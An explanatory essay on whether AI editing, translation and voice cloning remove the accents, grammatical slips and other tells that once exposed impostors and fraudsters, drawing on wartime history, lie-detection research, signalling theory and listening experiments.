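# Whether AI assistance erases the cultural and linguistic tells that exposed deceivers

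## Shibboleths, slips and how well people detect lies

A shibboleth is a word, a pronunciation or a piece of knowledge that people use to test whether a stranger belongs to their group. The name comes from the Book of Judges in the Hebrew Bible. The men of Gilead had defeated the tribe of Ephraim and held the fords of the River Jordan, which the survivors had to cross to get home. The Gileadites told each man who came to the water to say *shibboleth*, a word for an ear of grain. Ephraimites pronounced the first consonant differently, and the Gileadites killed those who said *sibboleth*. According to the text, forty-two thousand Ephraimites died.

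People use milder versions of the test in ordinary life. A customer distrusts an email supposedly from her bank because the grammar is off, or a recruiter wonders about an applicant who claims to come from Leeds but has never heard of its football club. Both have noticed a tell, a feature of speech, writing or behaviour that reveals something a person wants to hide. AI systems now correct, translate, rewrite and voice messages for anyone who asks. If bad grammar, odd idioms and foreign accents used to expose impostors, this help may erase those signs. How much that would matter depends on how well the signs worked before, and the evidence on that is more mixed than the famous stories suggest.

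### The checkpoints of December 1944

One of those stories comes from the German offensive in the Ardennes. In Operation Greif, the SS officer Otto Skorzeny sent small teams behind American lines in American jeeps and uniforms. About 2,000 men had volunteered when the German command asked units across its forces for English speakers. Only ten of them were fluent, according to the historian Mark Calhoun in the National WWII Museum's *Operation Greif* (2023). Skorzeny's language examiners put the thirty or forty men who spoke perfect English but knew no American slang in a separate category. The best speakers then spent a few weeks studying idioms and American films, and visited prison camps to watch American prisoners.

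Once word of the infiltrators got out, sentries began to question everyone. Some tested pronunciation, and an account on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare lists "wreath", "writhe" and "with nothing" among the test phrases. Other sentries asked for Sinatra's first name, the name of Mickey Mouse's girlfriend or the capital of a state.

Genuine Americans failed these tests. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the US Twelfth Army Group, wrote in his memoirs that sentries made him prove his identity three times. The first asked for the capital of Illinois and rejected the correct answer, Springfield, because he thought it was Chicago. Another asked about positions in American football, which Bradley knew. The third asked for the name of Betty Grable's current husband. Bradley didn't know, but the sentry let him through anyway. Military police arrested General Bruce Clarke and held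 him for a while because he insisted, while organising the defence of St. Vith, that the Chicago Cubs played in the American League (they play in the National). Troops also detained the photographer Robert Capa, who had a Hungarian accent, for not knowing the capital of Nebraska. Nervous troops shot dead several of their own side whom they mistook for Germans.

A test of local knowledge catches honest people who don't know the answer, and it works only if the sentry knows it. Two of the three checks Bradley faced would not have kept out a German, because one sentry had the wrong answer and another let him through after he failed.

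Routine checks of passwords and papers did catch Germans. On 17 or 18 December (accounts differ), military police at Aywaille, in Belgium, stopped three men in a jeep who could not give the day's password. A search found explosives, counterfeit money and the men's own German army pay books. Another team was caught because it had no valid trip ticket, the form that authorised a vehicle's journey, and a search found German uniforms under the American ones. The password was a kind of shibboleth, but an arbitrary one, so knowing American slang did not help anyone produce it. Meanwhile, a team whose members spoke English well enough to pose as traffic police stood at a road junction and sent an entire American regiment the wrong way.

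In the two captures with a clear record, the proof came from papers and from what was in the jeep. Two cases are a small sample, and sentries may well have stopped other infiltrators because of how they talked.

### Origin cues and lie cues

A pronunciation test can show that someone has an unfamiliar accent, but not where they come from or whether they have done anything wrong. After the Great Kantō earthquake of 1923, a rumour spread in Japan that Korean residents had poisoned the wells. Mobs stopped people in the street, made them say phrases that Korean speakers find hard, such as "fifteen yen fifty sen", and killed Koreans who failed. They also killed Chinese residents, and some Japanese from Okinawa and other outlying regions whose accents sounded strange.

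The mobs treated a cue to a person's origin as a cue to lying. The Okinawans died because the test was wrong about where they came from. It was often right about the Koreans' origin, but that was no evidence that anyone had poisoned a well.

An origin cue is a tell about where someone comes from or which group they belong to, such as an accent, a dialect word, an idiom carried over from another language, or a gap in local knowledge. A lie cue is a tell that a particular statement is false, such as a lack of detail in an account of something the speaker claims to have seen. An origin cue doesn't show that a statement is false, and a liar may have no foreign origin to reveal. One of Skorzeny's men could truthfully tell a sentry that the road ahead was under shellfire, even as his vowels revealed that he was German. An American quartermaster who had sold the regiment's petrol could lie about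 it in the accent of his home town and still answer any question about baseball.

A cue to someone's origin, such as an accent, can expose a lie only when the lie is about origin. Capa's accent exposed no lie, because he was not hiding that he was Hungarian. If a man says he grew up in Chicago, a German accent is evidence against that, but only some evidence, since plenty of people who grew up in Chicago had German parents. Officials face the same difficulty when they check a claimed origin by listening to how a person speaks, as some governments do with asylum seekers.

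The distinction matters for AI because a tool that repairs grammar directly alters origin cues but can leave the features that mark a statement as invented. For example, correcting the grammar of an account that lacks detail does not supply the missing detail.

### How well people judge lies

Many experiments have tested how well people detect lies, and on average people do only slightly better than chance. Typically, volunteers, often students, are filmed making true or false statements about their opinions or events they have witnessed, and other volunteers watch and say which statements are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, none of whom had special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

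Judges tended to believe the statements they were shown, correctly classifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They also called 39% of the truths lies, so an accusation from the average judge carries very little information. This tendency to believe also makes overall accuracy depend on the proportion of lies. Accuracy is 54% when half the statements are false, but the same judges would score about 60% if one in twenty were false, without being any better at detecting lies.

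Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of participants, but experience does not seem to explain much of the variation. A separate meta-analysis of 108 studies found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students.

People may detect lies poorly because they watch for the wrong things or because there is little to see. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these two explanations in four meta-analyses. One measured how strongly each of 66 behavioural cues, across 153 samples, correlated with a verdict of "lie". An impression of incompetence correlated strongly with that verdict, at 0.59. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues interpret the work as showing that judges rely largely on valid cues and fail mainly because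 those cues are weak. They also argue that judges do worse when they attend to gestures and other nonverbal behaviour, which is less informative than the words.

Most research linking apparent incompetence to being judged a liar concerns people talking, so applying it to written messages is a guess, but a clumsy email plausibly leaves the same impression. If so, readers have been treating bad English as a sign of lying, whether or not it was one. Honest people with poor English would have been wrongly suspected, and an AI tool that tidies their prose would help them as well as fraudsters.

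The wording of a statement gives some indication of whether it is true. Pfründer and colleagues cite a pooled average of 74.4% accuracy across 3,653 machine-learning models that researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The models learned from statements already labelled true or false, whereas a person reading one odd message has no labelled examples and usually cannot find out later whether their verdict was right.

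### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built a broader theory around people's tendency to believe others, known as truth bias. His truth-default theory holds that people believe what they are told, without first weighing whether it is true, unless something prompts suspicion. Levine considers this habit mostly sensible, because most communication is honest and someone who scrutinised every remark would gain little and offend many people.

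In experiments by Levine and his colleagues, warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but did not remove it. Suspicious judges were readier to say "lie", so they caught more of the lies but also disbelieved more of the truths. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the judges remained about as poor as before at telling lies from truths.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four language models on 700 statements from published deception research. In half of the runs, the model could also consult the main writings behind one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the theory and 54.6% without it, about the same as human accuracy. The theories did change how often the models judged statements to be true. That share was 88.1% when the models had the writings on truth-default theory, but only 32.2% when they had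 those on the verifiability approach, which expects honest people to offer details that someone could check. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not the strongest available by then, so the result doesn't show the best that AI judges can do. It is consistent with the view that a statement alone often contains too little information for a person or an AI to tell whether it is a lie.

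This would not surprise Levine. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, and point out that tasks of this kind rule out both, because the judge gets only a statement. These tasks also contain a far higher share of lies than everyday communication, which puts judges who tend to believe people at a disadvantage.

### How lies come to light

Sanchez's main reason to doubt that laboratory experiments describe everyday lie detection is that people in real situations have time to gather tangible evidence and to learn what the liar stood to gain. They can wait, make a phone call, ask a colleague or look at a receipt.

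In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. Most had found out afterwards, from other people, physical evidence, a confession or something they already knew that contradicted the story. Only 2.4% said they had relied on the liar's words or manner alone. The figure rises to 11.3% if it includes cases where behaviour was combined with other clues.

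These are memories of discovered lies, so they leave out lies that nobody discovered and lies that the victim sensed at once and then forgot. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. A later replication asked 75 students how they had *discovered* a lie and 83 others how they had come to *suspect* one. In the first group, 1.3% pointed to the liar's behaviour, compared with 43.4% in the second. Nobody checked whether the suspicions were correct, so the larger figure must include some false alarms. But it suggests that something about the person first seems off to the listener, who then starts to check and settles the matter that way.

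That is roughly what happened at Aywaille, though the trigger was a missing password rather than a nervous manner. It also makes weak tells more useful than the 54% figure would suggest. A misspelt email rarely proves fraud, but it may prompt the customer to ring her bank, and the call exposes the fraud. If truth-default theory is right that people believe what they are told until something prompts them to doubt it, removing the misspelling could mean she never calls, even though the bank's answer would have been just as decisive.

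### What an AI system does to a sentence

AI mediation means using an AI system to correct, rewrite, translate, generate or voice a message on a person's behalf. For written text, how much the system changes matters a good deal. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) compared light and heavy editing of essays by learners of English. The table shows the opening clause of the paper's example, by a writer whose first language is Hindi, at three levels of editing. It also includes an invented version for a fourth level, generation, which the paper did not test.

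| Level of editing | What the system does | The clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the text as written | Every English learner searches the way how to learn english |
| Minimal correction | Fixes errors only | Every English learner searches for the way to learn English |
| Fluency editing | Also makes the phrasing more natural | Every English learner searches for ways to learn English |
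| Paraphrase | Rewrites the whole text and keeps the meaning | Every English learner seeks ways to improve their skills |
| Generation | Writes new text from a request | People who take up English soon start looking for a method that suits them |

Minimal correction leaves some unusual phrasing in place. "Searches for the way to learn" is grammatical, but few native speakers would write it, and Uluslu and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing may reflect a Hindi sentence pattern. Fluency editing removes it. Paraphrasing also changes the vocabulary and slightly alters the meaning, in this case from learning English to improving one's skills. When AI generates the text, the writer doesn't need to use any English, since the request could be in Hindi.

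People do not always choose how heavily their text is edited. Uluslu and colleagues produced the fluency version by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small and widely available model, to correct the grammar, with no limit on how much it could change. Language models asked to correct grammar routinely change more than that, so someone who wanted only a spelling check may lose the traces of a first language without trying to hide anything. All five versions make the same claim about how learners of English behave, and the editing does not affect whether it is true.

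An English teacher in Delhi might recognise the unedited clause at once, while a bank customer in Ohio would sense only that something was wrong with it, and a fraud investigator might ignore the prose and look up the sender's account. Each cue therefore has to be assessed separately, to establish whether it ever distinguished impostors or liars from honest people, for which readers it did so, and whether the editing people actually use removes it.

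## When a tell carries information, and how AI use changes it

A customer who distrusts an email supposedly from her bank because of its spelling assumes that a fraudster would find it harder than a bank to write correct English. If he can write it as easily as the bank can, correct English no longer helps her work out who sent the email.

### Signs that are hard to fake

The game theorist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory of trust on the fact that nobody can observe a stranger's honesty or identity directly. People rely instead on signs they can see or hear, such as a uniform, a signature or an accent. This gives dishonest strangers a reason to display the signs people trust, which Bacharach and Gambetta call mimicry. A sign separates genuine people from mimics perfectly if, for genuine people but not for mimics, being believed is worth the money, effort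 or risk of punishment that displaying the sign involves. The day's password at a checkpoint in 1944 came close to meeting this standard, since American soldiers were given it and a German had to get it out of someone who knew it.

Most signs don't perfectly separate mimics from genuine people, because some mimics can produce them too. A sign still carries some information as long as mimics display it less often than genuine people do.

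On this account, hiding a bad sign is also mimicry, and honest people do it when they expect others to hold the sign against them. An honest job applicant with poor English has much the same reason as a fraudster to let an AI system correct her letter, so her use of one is weak evidence about whether she is honest.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why the difference in cost matters. In his model, an employer can't tell how productive applicants will be but can see how much education they have. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y*, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive ones half as much.

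Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she skips it and takes 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer's rule sorts the workers correctly, even though education makes nobody more productive here. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would do the same.

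If a new technology makes education half as hard for the less productive workers, it becomes equally hard for both groups. Everyone then gets the education, and the employer can no longer tell the groups apart. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any level that deters one group now deters the other. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) applies this reasoning to written job applications, which lose value as signals once AI makes them easy to produce.

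Spence calls characteristics that people can change "signals" and fixed ones, such as age, "indices". For most adults, the traces of a first language used to be close to an index, because removing them took years of practice or a skilled editor. With AI, a writer can now change them in seconds.

AI use also weakens a common defence against mimicry, which is to look for several signs at once. A fraudster without AI has to get the spelling, idiom and tone right separately, and each takes extra effort. A language model can fix all three in response to one request. It can't supply the day's password, or details of what the customer and her bank discussed last month, unless the fraudster has already obtained them.

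### Accents as protection against free riders

Some researchers think accents became important to people because they were hard to fake. In a group whose members help one another, a free rider accepts help and gives none back. Members could protect themselves by helping only people who carry a recognisable mark of the group, which evolutionary researchers call a tag. Clothing, tattoos and ways of speaking could all serve as tags. Daniel Nettle and Robin Dunbar argued that ways of speaking could protect cooperating groups in this way, and in 2012 the anthropologist Emma Cohen argued for accents in particular. As Goodman, Crema and colleagues summarise her argument in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (2024), accents are noticeable, easy to tell apart and present in every culture.

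People can fake tags. If a group helps anyone with a certain tattoo, outsiders have a reason to get the tattoo, and the more generous the group is, the stronger the reason. An accent takes longer to acquire, but people change their accents over a lifetime and some are good mimics. *Accents as honest signals of in-group membership* (2021) argues that as groups grew and attracted more impostors, signals of membership should have become more complex, and genuine members should have become better at recognising fakes. Listeners in the experiments by Goodman and colleagues recognised imitated accents more often than chance, but they made many mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether accents are hard enough to fake for the theory to work.

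Accents may also have diverged because groups lived apart, without protecting anyone from free riders. That matters for the evolutionary theory but not much for a sentry, who can use any accent that outsiders find hard to copy as a test. Goodman and colleagues suggest that some British and Irish accents, and local people's ear for impostors, developed over centuries of tension between groups. Voice software can change how hard it is to copy an accent within a few years, which leaves listeners little time to adapt.

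### How much a clumsy message proves

The strength of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among deceivers divided by its frequency among honest people. A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless, and a ratio below 1 means it points towards honesty. In Bond and DePaulo's review, the average judge's verdict of "lie" had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

For clumsy writing, let e_d be the share of deceivers who write clumsily without help and e_h the share of honest people who do. Let a_d and a_h be the shares of deceivers and of honest people who use AI that removes the clumsiness. Only those who don't use it still write clumsily, so the likelihood ratio is

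(1 − a_d) × e_d / ((1 − a_h) × e_h)

Suppose that, without AI, 60% of deceivers and 10% of honest people write clumsily, a likelihood ratio of 6. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The probability that a clumsy message is deceptive also depends on the base rate, the share of deceivers among everyone who writes. If the base rate is 5%, 500 of every 10,000 messages come from deceivers, and 300 of those are clumsy. Another 950 clumsy messages come from the 9,500 honest ones. A clumsy message therefore has a 24% chance (300 in 1,250) of being deceptive.

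That would be a good reason to ring the bank but not to accuse anyone, since three of every four clumsy messages are honest. If only one message in a thousand were deceptive, a clumsy message would have just a 0.6% chance of being deceptive.

The next table keeps the 5% base rate and varies the use of AI.

| Deceivers using AI | Honest people using AI | Deceivers still writing clumsily | Honest people still writing clumsily | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a clumsy message is deceptive |
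|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |
| 80% | 30% | 12% | 7% | 1.7 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% | 2% | 6 | 24% |
| 95% | 30% | 3% | 7% | 0.4 | 2% |

If 80% of deceivers and 30% of honest people use AI, clumsy writing becomes rarer among deceivers and less reliable as a warning. A reader who checks every clumsy message would check 12% of the deceptive ones, down from 60% before AI. Most of the messages she checks would be honest, and a larger share than before.

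When 80% of both deceivers and honest writers use AI, clumsy messages become much rarer, but each is as likely to come from a deceiver as it was before AI. The reader's suspicions are still right as often, so she may not notice that she now misses 88% of the deceivers. A sign's reliability depends on how the two groups' use of AI compares, but the share of deceivers it can catch depends only on the deceivers' use.

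If 30% of honest people use AI, clumsy writing becomes more common among honest people than among deceivers once more than about 88% of deceivers use it. A reader who still treats clumsy writing as a warning will then tend to pick out the wrong people. Deceivers might well adopt AI faster, since their income can depend on a convincing message. But honest people who write badly also have more to gain from AI than those who write well, and the formula depends on the share of *clumsy* writers who use it. If 80% of honest people with poor English use AI, the ratio stays at 6 even when the share of all honest people who use it is much lower.

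The example also assumes that AI removes all the clumsiness, but minimal correction often leaves some behind, as it did in the Hindi speaker's essay. If AI removed the clumsiness from only half of the messages it edited, the likelihood ratio in the second row would be 4.2 instead of 1.7. With these numbers, clumsiness could then never become evidence of honesty, because at least 30% of deceivers would still write clumsily, compared with at most 10% of honest people.

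AI use also changes what readers can infer from well-written messages, which are more numerous. Before AI, the probability that a well-written message came from a deceiver was 2.3%, less than half the base rate, so good English was mildly reassuring. In the second row, the probability is 4.7%, so good English is hardly reassuring.

### When more people try to deceive

Holding the base rate at 5% ignores the possibility that easier disguise draws more people into deception. Fearon's *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game between would-be impostors and an authority that decides whether to investigate people who all look genuine. Investigating is worthwhile only if the share of impostors among those people exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the cost of an investigation divided by the product of the loss from missing an impostor and the chance that an investigation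 exposes one. If an investigation costs 1, a missed impostor costs 100 and investigations expose half of the impostors they examine, the threshold is 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%.

The authority investigates more when impostors exceed that share, which leads some of them to give up, and investigates less when they fall below it, which leads more people to try. Over a wide range of conditions, the share settles at the threshold, however much impostors stand to gain. A tool that only makes it easier to look genuine would then lead to more investigations and leave the share of impostors at 2%, unless imposture became so attractive that people tried it even when they were sure to be investigated.

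The result is worse if the tool also helps impostors pass the investigation. If an investigation now exposes only one impostor in ten, the threshold rises to 1 / (100 × 0.1), or 10%, and the share of impostors can rise fivefold. The model therefore gives a reason to worry more about AI that can also deceive the investigator, for instance on a phone or video call, than about AI that only corrects a first email.

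In Fearon's model, the authority knows how common impostors are and never mistakes a genuine person for one. Sentries in the Ardennes didn't know how many infiltrators there were, and the one who questioned General Bradley didn't know the capital of Illinois. A bank customer is in a worse position than a government, because she sees few attempts and can't adjust to a rise in fraud that she hasn't heard about. The return to 2% is more plausible for an organisation that keeps records and can pay for more checks.

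### Shift and collapse

A reader who can no longer rely on bad grammar may be able to learn other tells, depending on what the AI does to the text. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, distinguish two cases. In a shift, rewriting changes how the signal looks, but a reader who gets used to rewritten text can learn to recognise it again. In a collapse, rewriting turns different messages into nearly the same text, and no reader can recover the difference.

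Suppose a tool translates emails from Portuguese into faultless English but often gives them an unusually formal closing. A bank clerk would find no spelling mistakes, but after reading a few hundred such emails, she might learn that the closing suggests a Portuguese original. The signal would then have moved from the spelling to the closing. If the tool instead gave emails by Portuguese and English speakers the same wording throughout, every feature of the text would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she could not use the text to tell the two groups apart.

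To separate shift from collapse, Chen and Chen first trained a model to read a signal in original messages and tested it on AI-polished ones. They then trained a model on polished messages and repeated the test. They count the part of the signal that retraining recovered as shifted and the rest as collapsed. In their main test, on hostile comments, the retrained model recovered 39% of what polishing had hidden. They studied signals such as hostility and politeness, with models as the readers, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a writer's origin survives.

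The method gives stronger evidence of a shift than of a collapse. If a retrained reader recovers part of a signal, that part was still in the text, but if it fails, a more capable reader or one with more examples might still succeed. Chen and Chen therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what readers with the same capacity and training can recover.

Human readers may also fail to learn the new sign after a shift. The clerk learned it because she saw hundreds of emails and could find out who had written them. A shift may be as damaging as a collapse for someone who receives only an occasional fraudulent email, while a bank that collects confirmed frauds could retrain its filters.

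Rewritten text can also reveal that the writer used AI, even if it reveals nothing else about them. In the second row of the table, 80% of deceivers and 30% of honest people use AI. If a reader could always recognise AI use, it would have a likelihood ratio of 2.7 as a sign of deception, higher than that of the remaining clumsiness. An AI-edited message would have a 12% probability of being deceptive, compared with 8% for a clumsy one. However, for every 10,000 messages, the reader would suspect 2,850 honest people along with 400 deceivers. The sign would become useless once honest people used AI as much as deceivers did.

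### Tells that scammers have a reason to keep

Cormac Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that some deceivers have good reason to keep their tells, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. The scam starts with an email asking for help with a fortune, and whoever agrees to help later has to send money. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country. By then the story was notorious, and Google's suggestions for "Nigeria" included "Nigerian scam". A scammer who was willing to invent a corrupt official and a secret deposit box could easily have named a different country.

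Herley argues that sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but each reply begins a long exchange that takes up his time. That time is wasted when someone grows suspicious and drops out. A story that most people find ridiculous puts them off before they reply, and the few who still reply are much more likely to send money. On this argument, a more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but less profit.

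Let C be the cost of pursuing one person and G the net gain from one who pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. People who would pay in this scam are probably much rarer, and Herley suggests one in 10,000 or fewer, so the scammer has to be selective.

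How selective a scammer should be depends on the same costs. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people are potential victims, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer, given a random person who would pay and one who wouldn't, can tell which is which 90% of the time. His most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of everyone else. He forgoes the other two thirds or so of potential victims because finding them would mean too many wasted conversations.

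Herley used the example to show that potential victims are safer when they are scarce. By the same equations, if AI cut the cost of a conversation to one eleventh and nothing else changed, the scammer's best strategy would be to pursue 82% of potential victims and 18% of everyone else. He would then profit from talking to fourteen times as many people who will never pay. He would no longer need such a ridiculous opening, and a believable one would let him reach more victims.

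Cheaper conversations also let a scammer fail more times before his money runs out. Herley imagines a scammer who starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim, which is another reason to pursue only the most gullible people. At 20 cents an attempt, he could afford 50,000 attempts and would almost certainly find a victim.

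If this is right, the people who lose most are those who used to dismiss the old emails. A reader who deleted anything about a Nigerian fortune was safe partly because the scammer didn't want her to reply. She may have more practice at recognising an absurd story than at resisting a believable one.

The filter need not disappear, though. Scammers still have to collect the money, which can mean recruiting people to move it out of the victim's bank account. If a person has to take over near the end, the scammer still doesn't want to waste that person's time. An AI system could screen victims during the conversation, perhaps by making a strange request and dropping anyone who objects. The implausible request would then come weeks into the conversation, after the victim has started to trust the sender.

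Herley inferred the scammers' reasoning from their costs and from the emails themselves, without evidence of what they intended. Scammers who copied old emails that had worked would send the same messages, and the filter would work even if they didn't understand it. His argument is about the unlikely story. People often extend it to bad spelling, but Herley himself thought the scam required mastery of a second language. A scammer who wants the filter can therefore use a language model to tell the Nigerian story in perfect English and still keep it.

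Herley also suggested fighting these scams with false victims who would waste the scammer's time. Volunteers already did this by hand, and AI could now do it on a much larger scale. But a scammer who uses AI to write his replies loses much less time to each false victim.

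## Listening experiments on accents, second languages and AI voices

A scammer who uses AI to write faultless emails may still have to phone his victim, and his accent can contradict his story. The theory that accents protect groups from free riders depends on listeners being able to hear when an accent is fake. Researchers have tested this with human mimics, but hardly at all with AI.

### Real and imitated accents

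In 2024, Goodman and colleagues tested seven accents: Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow, north-east England, Bristol, Essex and received pronunciation (RP), the accent of standard British English. Native speakers of each recorded themselves at home, reading sentences full of sounds that differ between the accents, such as "Kit strutted across the room". The same people then imitated recordings of the other accents by speakers of their own sex, trying each sentence twice. The researchers kept the six imitations of each accent they judged closest.

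Fifty-five of these volunteers then judged twelve clips of their own accent, six genuine and six imitated. Another 934 people from the UK and Ireland took part online. Those who spoke one of the seven accents did the same task, while everyone else heard one genuine and one imitated clip of each accent. About 62% of the 12,290 answers from both phases were right, against 50% expected from guessing. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the chance of a right answer at 62% to 73% for people judging their own accent and 56% to 65% for people who spoke none of the seven.

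A University of Cambridge press release gives a range of about 65% to 85% for listeners from Belfast, Glasgow, Dublin and the north-east, with Belfast the best. For listeners from London, Essex and Bristol, the ranges start just over 50% and end between 65% and 75%. These ranges show the statistical uncertainty in each group's average, so 85% is not the best Belfast listener's score. The "Londoners" were RP speakers. The researchers matched RP to London because more RP speakers live there than in any other city.

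Suppose a listener correctly identifies 75% of genuine accents and 75% of fake ones. Her verdict of "fake" is then three times as likely for a fake accent as for a genuine one, a likelihood ratio of 3. If 5% of her callers are impostors, a caller whose accent she judges fake has a 14% chance of being one.

The clips lasted only two or three seconds, and the researchers expect people to do better with more speech. They cite work by Hoskin and Foulkes on the longer tests used to check asylum seekers' origins, in which Syrians judging whether a speaker was authentic were correct about 90% to 100% of the time.

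For a 2025 follow-up, Goodman and colleagues put the same test on newspaper websites and opened it to anyone in the world. They collected 28,100 answers from 2,033 people, most of them in the United States, and only about 54.5% were right. For each group, the table gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true success rate, according to their model.

| Listener's own accent | Number of listeners | Chance of a right answer |
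|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 42 | 71–80% |
| Glasgow | 34 | 71–81% |
| Belfast | 28 | 62–75% |
| Bristol | 4 | 52–78% |
| RP | 60 | 50–60% |
| Essex | 8 | 46–69% |
| North-east England | 5 | 40–66% |
| None of the seven | 1,852 | 50–57% |

Speakers from Dublin, Glasgow and Belfast again did well, and RP speakers again did little better than guessing. The Bristol, Essex and north-east groups were too small to confirm or contradict the earlier results.

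### Why some places did better

Jonathan Goodman, who led both studies, attributes the regional differences to cultural homogeneity, meaning how far people in an area share the same values. Tension with south-east England would have made people in Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow and the north-east listen for impostors, while people in London and Essex, who are used to hearing many accents, had less reason to do so.

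There is little evidence for this explanation. The researchers did not measure shared values, and their rough check of whether an area's ethnic diversity predicted its score was inconclusive. Seven accents are also too few to separate the effect of a history of conflict from that of other differences between the places, such as their distance from London or how much their accents differ from RP.

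Another problem is that each native group judged only its own accent, so the high scores in Glasgow could mean either that Glaswegians are good at detecting fakes or that the mimics did the accent badly. The follow-up rejects the second explanation because RP speakers did no better than the mostly American listeners who spoke none of the accents. But the RP speakers heard only RP clips, so their scores can't show how good the fake Glaswegian accents were.

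The 2024 study offers a more useful comparison between native listeners and outsiders. Native listeners from Dublin, Glasgow and the north-east did better than outsiders on clips of their own accents. Growing up with one of these accents therefore seems to help, but this doesn't show that Glaswegians listen more keenly than people from Essex.

Familiarity could explain much of the pattern without any history of conflict. People all over Britain hear RP on television, so outsiders may know it almost as well as native speakers do, which would shrink the native advantage. The mimics have also heard it all their lives, which may make their imitations harder for everyone to catch. In the follow-up, listeners in the UK and Ireland who spoke none of the seven accents had a 53% to 62% chance of being right, compared with 50% to 57% for those in other English-speaking countries. The difference is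 consistent with this explanation, although the ranges overlap.

Having Glaswegians judge fake Essex accents, and Essex listeners judge fake Glaswegian ones, would help to explain the Glaswegians' advantage. If Glaswegians are better listeners in general, they should do well with both accents. If they simply know their own accent, their advantage should disappear when they judge Essex accents.

### Lies told in a second language

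A false accent exposes a lie about origin, but a second language might also make other lies easier to detect. In *Detecting deception in second-language speakers*, Da Silva and Leach (2013) filmed 30 native and second-language speakers of English who lied or told the truth about a transgression, and asked 51 students to judge them. Because second-language speakers may show signs that people associate with lying, the researchers predicted that students would call them liars more often and detect their lies more accurately.

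A later experiment with films from that study contradicted the prediction about accuracy. In *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, 284 students judged whether the speakers were telling the truth about cheating on a test, and they judged native speakers more accurately. Students less proficient in English were more inclined to believe the speakers.

Evans and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Lie Detection is More Effective*, their observers rated true and false statements about the speakers' lives and opinions, and were most accurate with the least proficient speakers. The observers were also less likely to believe those speakers than fluent ones.

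*Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non-native speakers versus native speakers* (Wylie, Pena and Miller, 2022) reviews eleven studies. Judges distinguished non-native speakers' lies from truths at better than chance in four samples. Most of the studies found that judges leaned towards disbelieving non-native speakers. Speaking a second language has a fairly consistent effect on how readily a speaker is believed, but its effect on judges' accuracy varies between studies. This fits the strong link between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar, since someone searching for a word in a second language can easily seem incompetent.

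Hearing an accent may also make lies harder to detect. In an experiment with mock border-control interviews, evaluators judged second-language speakers more accurately when they read a transcript or watched a silent video than when they could hear the speaker. If the accent was the reason, software that removed it would not deprive a judge of a useful lie cue, and might even make her more accurate.

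Changing a speaker's accent could also make a listener more willing to believe him, whether or not he is lying. The size of this effect is unclear, because he would still make grammatical mistakes and pause to find words. These experiments don't show how much of the disbelief comes from the accent, including prejudice against it, and how much comes from halting speech.

### Telling clones from people

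A voice clone is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a real person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. When 304 listeners heard a real voice paired with its clone, they judged that both were the same person about 80% of the time. They seldom confused two different people, even though the researchers had paired people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners, who knew that some of the voices were artificial, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

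Listeners did better when the words came from unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This advice may work less well against a person using a voice changer, which can preserve the speaker's natural timing and hesitations, unlike the clones in the experiment, which were generated from transcripts.

British listeners found clones even harder to recognise in an experiment by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices "human", so they could barely tell the two apart. However, the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, and listeners in other experiments often say they rely on such sounds.

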